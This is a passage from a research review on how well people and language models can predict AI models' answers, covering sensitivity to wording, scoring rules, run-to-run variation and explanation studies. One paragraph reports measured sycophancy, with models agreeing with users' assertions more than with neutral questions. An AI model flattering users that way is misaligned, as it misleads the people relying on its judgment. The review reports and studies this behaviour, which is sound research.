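Only the top-right and bottom-left cells contain diagnostic items, and the top-right ones are scarce because "no change" is usually the right prediction for a paraphrase. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) used far more questions and found that, after one paraphrase, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 4.5% to 9.9% of the questions it had first answered correctly, depending on the question set and the version of the paraphrasing model. Always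 predicting "no change" on these questions would therefore have been right at least 90% of the time, even though the researchers had built the paraphrasing model to probe for failures.

Researchers can find more diagnostic items by trying many paraphrases of each question. When scored on the worst of several paraphrases, GPT-5 failed on 12% to 26% of the questions it had first answered correctly. A test could then use equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, as Hase and Bansal did with their edits. Researchers would also have to ask each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same wording.

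Some edits fall between the two rows of the table. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of engaging critically. It compared questions such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" with assertions of the same claim. Across GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for assertions than for questions, and they rose further when the user expressed conviction. An assertion keeps the claim but also reveals what the user thinks, so someone who knows about sycophancy could predict the direction of the change.

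The bottom-left cell also has real examples. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *FramingQA*, gave models a message from someone who wanted to know which office of a company to name in a small claims case. The correct answer was yes to "Is this a courts question?" and no to "This is not a courts question, correct?" In the paper's example, the model answered yes to both. A person who expects the model to know the law would predict one yes and one no, while a person who knows that it tends to agree would predict both answers correctly. The study tested nine open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the best current models.

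### How much wording affects recent models

A model's average accuracy can hide most of the effect of wording, because rewording makes some answers worse and others better. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. People who checked about 1,250 of the paraphrases agreed that 92% to 98% of them had exactly the same meaning as the original. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when each question was scored by the model's most common result across all the wordings. Yet the two results differed for 13.9% of the questions. For some of these, the model was right with the original wording and usually wrong with the others.

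Changes in opposite directions also cancel out on logic puzzles. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), adding irrelevant information made GPT-5-mini switch from right to wrong on 14.8% of puzzles and from wrong to right on 14.6%. Average accuracy barely moved, but someone who always predicted "no change" would have been wrong on more than a quarter of the puzzles. A stable average is therefore only limited evidence of stable answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on reworded versions of 262 questions, such as whether to deal first with a painting or a dog in a raincoat when it starts to rain. It reports no reliable shift in the models' choices, though individual choices may still have changed.

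Part of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from poor scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid answer matching often marked correct answers wrong because the model had used a synonym or paraphrase. They conclude that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed. A prediction test with the same flaw would penalise people who correctly predicted that an answer's meaning would stay the same.

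In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and worded this requirement in several ways. A program counted the words in each answer, so scoring can't explain the results. The table shows the results for eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Instruction | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
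| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

These instructions would make good items for a success-prediction test. "Do not fail to answer" did as well as the positive version, though a user who has noticed that models struggle with negative instructions might expect it to do badly. The two instructions that begin with "Avoid" differ by 18 points. Word order can also lower compliance. In a comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive instruction lowered it from 54.9% to 36.7%.

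Knowing how one model responds to a rewording may not help a user predict how another will respond. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of the eleven models when told "Answer using exactly N words" but fifth when told "Use no word count except N". GPT-5.5 might follow these instructions more reliably in normal use, because Zhan and colleagues ran it with its reasoning turned off.

Wording can also affect answers to open-ended requests, although these requests are harder to reword without changing their meaning. *AlienBench* (2026) scored models on the novelty of the alien creatures they described. Mistral Large 4, the model most sensitive to wording, averaged 5.16 with the standard prompt and 5.27 with one that asked it to "envision" a creature on "an alien world". Its average rose to 7.97 with a prompt that asked what the creature looks like and how it lives. That prompt arguably requests more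 detail, so a user might have foreseen some of the increase.

### Hong and Roth's seven kinds of edit

To test GPT-4's explanations, Hong and Roth paired each of 50 StrategyQA questions with seven follow-up questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each wrote one, and were instructed to choose a question whose answer they could confidently guess. The other four came from edits inspired by pragmatics, the study of how meaning depends on context and shared assumptions.

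| Edit | Original question | Edited question |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition flip: change an assumption behind the question | Did the king of France visit Berlin? | If France had a president instead of a king, would the president visit Berlin? |
| Lexical substitution: replace a key term with a related one | Could a cheetah outrun a car? | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? |
| Scalar adjustment: make a word such as "all" weaker or stronger | Do all birds fly? | Do some birds fly? |
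| Contextualization: add relevant facts | Is this animal a good pet? | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? |

All four examples change the meaning, so this was not a test of pure paraphrase. GPT-4 wrote the presupposition flips under instructions to find a condition that would reverse the original answer.

The 28 participants were students, and most used language models frequently. They saw GPT-4's explanations only in the second of two rounds. With every prediction, they gave a confidence rating and a reason. Each round produced 100 predictions for each kind of edit. The last column of the table gives the score for always predicting that the answer will stay the same. This score is based on how often each kind of edit changed the model's answer in general, so it may not be exact for the 50 questions that participants saw.

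| Edit | Without explanation | With explanation | Always predicting "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% | 47% |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | 60% |
| Contextualization | 76% | 82% | 65% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 48% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | 54% |

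For three of the designed edits, people did much better than the simple strategy even without an explanation. They apparently had a good idea of when an added fact or a weaker word would change GPT-4's answer. This may only mean that they knew the correct answers and GPT-4 usually gave them, since the study did not balance GPT-4's right and wrong answers.

The strangest result is that people predicted the presupposition flips less accurately than a coin toss would have. In one of these items, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up asked whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. GPT-4's explanation had mentioned the different shapes and weights, and also that the game would damage the Oscars. The modification removes only the first objection.

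Hong and Roth suggest that such explanations left people unsure how GPT-4 would respond to the new condition. But uncertainty alone would produce scores near 50%, and the first-round score of 36% suggests a systematic error. No single rule accounts for it. People got 64% of the predictions wrong, so if GPT-4's answer stayed the same for 47% of the items and changed for 53%, at least 17% of all predictions must have missed a real change and at least 11% must have expected a change that did not happen. Chance may have contributed, because the 100 predictions covered only 50 follow-ups, and a mistake in the answer key could also push scores below 50%.

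### Testing the gain from explanations

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve people's predictions. The overall gain of 2 points amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If all the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference between the rounds would be

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +7 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. For the four designed edits alone, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.5%, but the standard error is then about 3.3 points, so that gain is not clearly different from zero either.

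This calculation ignores the fact that the same people predicted answers in both rounds. If each person judged the same items twice, a paired analysis would be more sensitive, because it sets aside the items on which a person made the same prediction both times. It requires two counts, the number of predictions that went from wrong to right (b) and the number that went from right to wrong (c). McNemar's test, the standard method, divides the net gain by its standard error under the assumption that explanations have no effect:

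z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The study gives only the net gain of about 14, which several pairs of counts could produce.

| Wrong to right (b) | Right to wrong (c) | Predictions that changed | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 | 20 | 3.1 |
| 32 | 18 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 57 | 43 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 107 | 93 | 200 | 1.0 |

The gain would therefore be significant only if people changed no more than about 50 of their 700 predictions after reading the explanations. Some of the changes they made were for the worse. For example, one participant abandoned a correct prediction because GPT-4's explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which seemed to imply that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

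A full analysis would also have to adjust for each person making about 25 predictions per round and for several people possibly judging the same item. As in Hase and Bansal's study, even a clear gain might come from practice, because no group did the second round without explanations.

### More confidence with little more accuracy

People became much more confident that they could predict GPT-4, but not much better at predicting it. Their average confidence rating rose from 3.21 to 4.38, more than a quarter of the distance from the lowest rating to the highest. In ordinary use, someone in this position may stop checking how the model responds to a different wording.

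The ratings do not show exactly how overconfident people were. A rating of 4 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right, so researchers can't compare it directly with an accuracy of 63%. Participants also rated how confident they were that they could "reason about" the answer, and an explanation gives them more to reason about even if it doesn't improve their prediction. If participants had instead estimated the probability that each prediction was correct, researchers could have compared the average estimate with the share of predictions that were correct. The averages also don't show whether confidence rose more for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

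### Repeating the original answer

A person who is unsure how a model will answer a follow-up may just predict its original answer again. Hong and Roth wanted to know whether users do this and whether explanations reduce it, but they measured the tendency in language models standing in for people. Some human participants described the strategy in their written reasons, though the instructions had suggested predicting the same answer when the conditions were the same.

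The measure is the share of predictions that match GPT-4's original answer. When GPT-4.1, the stronger of the two predictors, saw GPT-4's explanations, this share fell by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the edit and the type of explanation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker predictor, it fell by up to 24 points and in two cases rose by about 1 point. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up, the share fell by 20 to 30 points for both predictors.

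Hong and Roth treat repetition as clearly undesirable when the original answer was wrong. That would make sense if the predictor had to give the correct answer, but the task is to predict GPT-4, which may repeat its mistake. Repetition is excessive only if the predictor expects the same answer more often than the model gives it:

excess repetition = share of predictions that match the original answer − share of the model's new answers that match it.

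Suppose a model keeps its original answer after 60% of lexical substitutions, but a predictor expects it to do so after 70%. The predictor's figure is 10 points too high, and an explanation that lowered it to 50% would leave it 10 points too low. The study reports only how much the predictors' figures changed, so it is unclear how far they exceeded the model's, if they did at all.

### Whether users expect wording to matter

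For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed twenty people, recruited at a university, who used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Participants generally felt that phrasing was important and that rewording a question would change the answer. Many also believed that repeating a question word for word later would get the same answer, as long as Copilot's sources had not changed.

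The Copilot users disagreed about which wording works best. Some gave as much detail as possible, expecting a detailed answer, while others split a request into short prompts because they thought Copilot misses details in long ones. Most had worked out their strategy by trial and error, and some had picked up tips from friends or social media. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, they often blamed their own prompt. People may learn the wrong lesson from trial and error. *What's the Difference?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people without AI expertise overgeneralised from single examples.

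People can expect wording to matter without knowing which wordings matter. Seymour and colleagues did not ask participants to predict Copilot's answers, and the word-count instructions suggest that doing so would be difficult. When Zhan and colleagues asked people what such instructions meant, they sometimes agreed unanimously on the required number of words even where the models behaved very differently. Someone who relies on the meaning of an instruction has no reason to expect that difference.

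## Scoring predictions of free-text answers that vary from run to run

Most of the tests described so far had only a few possible answers, such as yes and no, but chatbots usually answer in sentences. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a long answer, so researchers need another way to decide whether a prediction was right. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, so a prediction may match one answer but not the next.

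### Turning an explanation into a checklist

Limpijankit and colleagues dealt with the problem of wording by asking what a reader should expect an answer to contain. They adapted Chen and colleagues' test to summarising news articles and answering health questions from a Taiwanese medical website. The model also explained each answer. For summaries, it had to describe its approach in general terms without revealing the topic. For medical advice, it had to cover the patient's details, possible causes and next steps.

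One sample article in the researchers' instructions is about a woman who gave a kidney to a stranger. The sample explanation lists four things a summary should include: the person's key decision, the reasons for its success, the main outcomes and some statistics. GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into points like these and wrote new articles that the explanation should also apply to. Human judges then checked which points appeared in each new article and in the model's summary of it. If all four points are in the article, a reader should expect all four in the summary. A summary with three of them has a precision of 3/4. The researchers leave out any article that lacks one of the points.

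Medical advice requires two lists, one of the patient's details and one of the recommended actions, because a symptom in the question may not reappear in the answer. The judges looked for the details in the new question and the actions in the new answer. They were students in a research group at Columbia University, three for each task, and did not need medical knowledge.

| | News summaries | Medical advice |
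|---|---|---|
| Explanations that GPT-4 Turbo split correctly | 96% | 57% |
| New inputs that contained every point | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Precision, explanation before the answer | 81% | 51% |
| Precision, explanation after the answer | 89% | 59% |
| Generality, explanation before the answer | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Generality, explanation after the answer | 0.49 | 0.26 |

The researchers repeated the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Precision ranged from 66% to 93% for summaries and from 46% to 66% for medical advice.

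Nobody in this study wrote down a prediction. The judges saw the model's answer, so the score measures whether that answer matched what the model's explanation implied. Using it to measure prediction assumes that readers would have drawn the same implications from the explanation. The score also favours vague explanations. For example, an explanation implying that a summary of a news article will mention the key event would score well, but almost any summary does that, and a reader would expect it without an explanation. Long answers have an advantage because the score penalises missing points but not additions, even ones that contradict the explanation.

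Limpijankit and colleagues consider their method less suitable for medical advice, partly because GPT-4 Turbo made many mistakes with it. For example, the model treated "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when it was a possible cause.

The researchers add that a small change to a medical question can alter the advice. In their example, the model might advise a person with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly. If the person also mentions a new high-caffeine supplement, the model might recommend stopping it. Because the second question contains every detail of the first, the test still counts the original advice as correct and penalises the model for a sensible answer.

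The researchers nevertheless attribute the low medical scores to the model rather than to their test, because precision rose to 100% when they gave the model its earlier explanation. This check is weak because the model can then copy every recommendation from the explanation, including ones that no longer suit the patient.

### Properties, decoys and similarity

A researcher can avoid the problem of wording by asking about a single property of the answer, such as whether it will contain a particular mistake. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this for a wide range of behaviours in *Would this change your answer?*, with language models as the predictors. In 26 of 30 answers, the model Gemma 3 wrongly described the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. When the researchers renamed two inputs in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made this mistake in only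 1 of 30. The predictor had to judge whether such an edit would change how often the behaviour occurred.

This method tests knowledge of only one feature of the answer. Its weakness is that some features are very easy to predict. For example, anyone can predict that a chatbot's answer will be polite. Karvonen and colleagues made guessing harder by including edits that seemed likely to change the behaviour but did not.

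Chen and colleagues suggested another method, which they did not test. A person would see the model's real answer mixed with fake ones and try to pick out the real one. The fakes have to differ from the real answer in the way the model's explanation describes. If a model explains that a summary should include the names of people and places, the fakes should leave those names out.

If people have to pick the model's real answer from a list that includes three fakes, they will be right 25% of the time by guessing. They can do much better by recognising the model's usual length, layout or tone, even if they can't predict what it will say. A researcher could prevent this by having the same model write the fakes, but then a fake might be an answer that the model would give on another run. Picking out an answer is also easier than predicting one, and users have no list to choose from before they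 send a prompt.

People can also write the answer they expect, and the researcher can score how similar it is to the real one. In their study of paired questions about a passage, Hong and Roth used exact matches and a measure of word overlap called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Here precision is the share of predicted words that appear in the real answer, and recall is the share of the real answer's words that appear in the prediction. Suppose a model answers "Take it with food". The prediction "Do not take it with food" has a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 4/4, so its F1 is 0.8. The prediction "Have it after meals" shares only the word "it" and has an F1 of 0.25, although it is much closer in meaning.

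A human or a language model can judge how close a prediction is in meaning to the tested system's answer. This rewards people who know roughly what the system will answer, but it also rewards people who write something safe and general, such as "See a doctor if it gets worse", which resembles a lot of medical advice.

Language models are also inconsistent judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models repeatedly chose between the same pairs of answers, and each changed its verdict about 14% of the time on average. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed at most 0.24% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. An inconsistent judge can make a good prediction look bad, so researchers should have it score some answers more than once.

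### Different answers to the same prompt

A language model writes one short piece of text at a time, usually choosing at random among the likely next pieces. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), almost every run produced a new answer at a temperature of 0.7. At 0, the least random setting, the share of distinct outputs was still about 24% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model.

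*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't set GPT-5's temperature, and that differences in how the hardware processes a request can change an answer even at a temperature of 0. However, GPT-5's success rate stayed close to 96% across three runs of that study's task.

Many of these differences affect only the wording, but some change the conclusion. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 hard questions from real court cases and asked models which side should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes chose different winners when asked the same question again, even at a temperature of 0. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' language skills, answers at this setting vary only on the few items where two options are almost equally likely.

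*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that run-to-run variation undermines common tests of whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. These tests assume that the same reasoning leads to the same answer, but a model can give different answers and explanations for an identical prompt. The paper concludes that the output of a single run should not count as definitive evidence.

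Their argument also applies to counterfactual simulation. Suppose a model answers yes in 70% of runs, both before and after an edit that has no effect. If a researcher runs each version once, the two answers will differ 42% of the time, making it seem that the edit mattered. The argument matters little for questions that get the same answer every time, and researchers can identify those by running each question repeatedly.

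### A model that answers yes in 70% of runs

The best single guess about this model is "yes", which is right 70% of the time. Two runs of the model agree if both answers are yes or both are no, which happens

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58,

or 58% of the time. An exact copy of the model would therefore be a worse predictor than a person who always guesses "yes". Someone who knows the 70% figure and guesses "no" three times in ten to match it would also score only 58%.

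A yes-or-no guess reveals little about how often a person expects the model to answer yes. Someone who thinks it does so in 55% of runs and someone who thinks it always does will both guess "yes". Asking for a probability distinguishes between them. These forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

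| Forecast of "yes" | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If p is the true probability of yes and q is the forecast, then

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The predictor can't change the first part, which comes from the model's randomness. The second part is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. A person who believes the probability is 70% will therefore expect the best score from forecasting 70%. Statisticians call such a score proper.

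Some other natural scoring rules are not proper. Suppose a researcher uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 then has an expected error of 0.42 if they forecast 0.7 but only 0.30 if they forecast 1.0, so they do better by exaggerating.

The bonus in He and colleagues' experiment, for predictions within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice, has a different flaw. Suppose a person thinks GPT-4o either almost always cooperates in a game or almost never does, and considers both equally likely. Their honest estimate of the average is 50%, but they are more likely to get the bonus if they predict a number near 0% or 100%.

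### How many runs to collect

A researcher who wants to know how often a model answers yes has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If the true figure is 70%, the approximate 95% margin of error is as follows.

| Runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±28 points |
| 30 | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

If a system's true rate of answering yes is 70%, ten runs could easily produce five yeses or nine. A person who correctly forecasts 70% will then seem wrong when compared with the measured rate. The expected squared error of a perfect forecast is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of runs. For a true rate of 70%, this is 0.021 with ten runs and 0.007 with thirty.

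An average Brier score over many questions does not have this problem. It compares each forecast with an actual answer, so one run per question is enough for a fair average. A researcher needs more runs to tell whether a person was right about a particular question.

Karvonen and colleagues ran each version of a prompt 30 times. They counted an edit as changing a behaviour if it moved the measured rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 points or less. An edit with no effect would appear to cause a 50-point change less than once in a thousand tries. They left out edits that produced changes in between, so the test excludes moderate effects, which may be harder to predict.

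The researchers also filtered out unstable behaviours. In one example, the name of a story's main character switched from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor changes to the prompt. They did not expect anyone to predict such effects from current knowledge of a model.

Studies that use different numbers of runs are hard to compare. A model that answers yes 70% of the time gives conflicting answers in 42% of pairs of runs, 63% of sets of three and 97% of sets of ten. *Pinned and Still Unstable* therefore recommends reporting the number of runs along with any measure of instability.

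### The best attainable score

To interpret a prediction score, readers need to know the highest score a person could expect to get. Suppose a model gives its usual answer in 95% of runs on half of the test questions, and in 60% of runs on the other half. A person who knows the usual answer to every question will be right 77.5% of the time on average. A score of 75% on this test is therefore close to the best achievable, although it would be mediocre if the model always gave the same answer to each question.

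Researchers can overestimate this ceiling if they use only a few runs. For a model that answers yes 70% of the time, the most common answer in a set of three runs makes up 79% of the set on average. The best attainable Brier score is easier to estimate. If a model answers yes with probability p, this score is p(1 − p), and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the score is half the disagreement rate. A disagreement rate of 42% gives a score of 0.21.

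*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (Żatuchin, 2026) provides data for a worked example. Żatuchin forecast the probability that Gemini 3.1 Pro would name particular brands when asked to recommend business software, such as project management tools. He used 54 questions with four brands each, or 216 combinations, and collected three new answers to every question. The forecasts came from simple formulas, but a researcher could ask people to estimate the same probabilities. The table shows the scores for answers collected about eight hours after the most recent answers used in the forecasts.

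| Basis of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| How often Gemini named any of the brands | 0.235 |
| How often it named this brand across questions | 0.105 |
| How often it named this brand in six earlier answers to the same question | 0.026 |

The three new answers disagreed about the brand in 14 of the 216 combinations. Three runs disagree with probability 3p(1 − p), and the best attainable score is p(1 − p), so the best score here was about a third of 14/216, or 0.022. The forecast from six earlier answers therefore achieved about 95% of the possible improvement over the forecast based on the brand alone. This figure is rough because it depends on only 14 combinations.

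Most of the combinations were easy to forecast because Gemini named the brand every time or never. An earlier formula by Żatuchin gave probabilities that weren't extreme enough for these combinations, at most about 0.9 even when all three earlier answers had named the brand. It scored 0.059 on the same new answers. The six-answer forecast remained accurate, scoring 0.027 after 30 days and 0.033 after 52. It did worse on the answers of a smaller Gemini model (0.079), so a forecaster needs experience with the model being predicted.

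Repeated runs show how much of a model's behaviour is random, but not how much of the rest a person could predict. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the highest achievable score on their test, since some effects of editing a prompt may be impossible to predict without running the edited version. They therefore compare each predictor that has extra information with one given only the original conversation.

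### People's forecasts of an AI's answers

Few studies have asked people how often a model will give each answer. For *ALMANACS*, ten college-educated people each spent 40 hours estimating the probability that a small language model would answer yes to questions with no objectively correct answer. In one question, a doctor had to decide which of two groups should receive a limited supply of vaccine. Before each forecast, participants saw ten similar questions and the model's probability of answering yes to each. In some conditions, they also saw explanations. No type of explanation clearly improved the forecasts overall, though two types helped on questions about hiring.

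The researchers read the true probabilities directly from the model instead of estimating them from repeated runs. This is possible only if the developer makes the probabilities available and the answer is very short. He et al. used the same method for GPT-4o but had to ask two Gemini models each question 1,000 times.

One problem in He and colleagues' study was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. On average, participants predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate 51% of the time, but it cooperated 10% of the time.

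The study did not use Brier scores, but the published averages are enough to calculate one. A perfect forecast of a single choice by GPT-4o would have an expected score of 0.09. The average prediction was 41 points too high, and individual predictions had a standard deviation of 26 points, so the average participant's expected score was

0.09 + 0.41² + 0.26² ≈ 0.33.

Participants would have done better by always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Unlike the people in *ALMANACS*, they had seen no examples of the model's choices.

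## Language models in place of human predictors

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many recent studies use a language model to make the predictions. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 target models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Covering every pair for every model, once with explanations and once without, takes 252,000 predictions (7,000 × 18 × 2). The 28 people in Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4 made about 50 predictions each. At that rate, the same work would take roughly 5,000 people.

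A language model can also predict the same answer twice without practice or fatigue affecting the second prediction, because it keeps no memory between prompts.

A language model is a suitable predictor for Mayne and colleagues' purpose because they want to know whether explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the target model reached its answer. They argue that a faithful explanation should help any observer predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs.

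A language model's predictions are weaker evidence about people's understanding than people's own predictions. The model may know facts that a reader doesn't, and may take in every word of an explanation that a reader would skim. It may also resemble the target model, since developers train language models on similar text. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, using a language model in place of people is a functionally-grounded evaluation, which should rest on earlier experiments with people.

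### Explaining decisions about patients and employees

Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets. Six contain records of real or realistic cases, such as heart patients, employees who might leave their jobs and people in the 1994 US census. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers turned each record into a short description and asked the target model a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the patient has heart disease. The model answered and explained its answer.

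The follow-up question described another record from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features. Using existing records avoided the impossible combinations that automatic edits can produce, such as medically inconsistent patients. The predictor saw the first question, the target model's answer and the follow-up question, and predicted the target's answer to the follow-up with and without the explanation. Five language models served as predictors.

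The researchers report the normalized simulatability gain, which divides the ordinary gain by the largest gain still possible:

normalized gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A_with and A_without are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the normalized gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. The same 6 points are worth only 0.15 if accuracy starts at 0.60, because there was more room to improve. A value of 0.30 means that the explanations removed 30% of the errors on balance. They may have corrected more than that and introduced some new ones.

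The measure becomes unstable when accuracy is already high. If accuracy is already 0.95, a change of one percentage point in A_with moves the normalized gain by 0.20. The formula also assumes that perfect prediction is possible, which it isn't if the target model's answers vary from run to run. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew the model's usual answer would reach a normalized gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual figures were 36% and 35%, so random variation explains only part of the shortfall from 100%.

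Across the 18 target models, the ordinary gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and the normalized gain from 11% to 37%. The table shows five of them.

| Target model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
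| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. The subject mattered more than model size. The average normalized gain was 43% for the diabetes records and 6% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse.

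### How much of the gain depends on the predictor

The gain also varied by predictor. The last two columns show how often each predictor expected a different answer when the target model gave the same one.

| Predictor | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalized gain | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
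| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points and the others 11 or 12. Normalizing narrows this difference but doesn't remove it. A person might gain as much as the weaker predictors, as little as the stronger ones, or nothing. But the predictors largely agreed on which target models gave the more useful explanations, so the results are better for ranking explanations than for measuring how much they help.

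Without explanations, every predictor too often predicted that the target models would change their answers, and explanations reduced this bias. If the target models kept their original answer on about two-thirds of the pairs, the reduction in bias alone would account for nearly all of the gain from explanations for four of the five predictors. People may not share this bias. Some of Hong and Roth's participants said they assumed GPT-4 would repeat its answer, so an explanation that led them to expect fewer changes would not have helped them much.

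Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help, regardless of which model wrote it. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. The follow-up question described an employee who had more education and had been there longer. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer when given its own explanation, but were wrong when given Claude's.

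Such cases were the exception. Depending on the family, the normalized gain was 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with another model's. Another model's explanations therefore gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. The advantage of a model's own explanations was statistically clear in every family, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but it amounts to roughly one percentage point of accuracy or less. The explanations helped predictors mostly by giving general information about the case or a reason to stick with the original answer.

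### Explanations that misled every predictor

For 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the target model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. In one, GPT-5.2 said it would avoid active measures in the trolley-style dilemma, but this did not hold once the men and women swapped places. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

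In the census data, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education, which has an obvious bearing on income, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. These results do not support the idea, which the previous example might suggest, that explanations fail mainly where the real reason would look bad.

"Misleading" is a strong word for some of these cases. The definition requires only that all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation, and some may have been wrong without it too. The target model may also have given an unusual answer on that run. Each predictor was wrong about 20% of the time, so if their mistakes were independent, all five would have been wrong on 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of the items. Their mistakes clearly had common causes, so agreement among five language models is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent readers.

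### No benefit for behaviour found in real conversations

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues reported a very different result for explanations "in the wild". They searched mostly real conversations for unexpected behaviour, such as Gemma 3's mistake about a piece of code. Predictors then judged whether editing the prompt would change the behaviour.

In one part of the study, Qwen 3 8B and the much larger Qwen 3.5 397B explained their own behaviour. Five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation with or without the explanation. The explanations did not improve the predictions.

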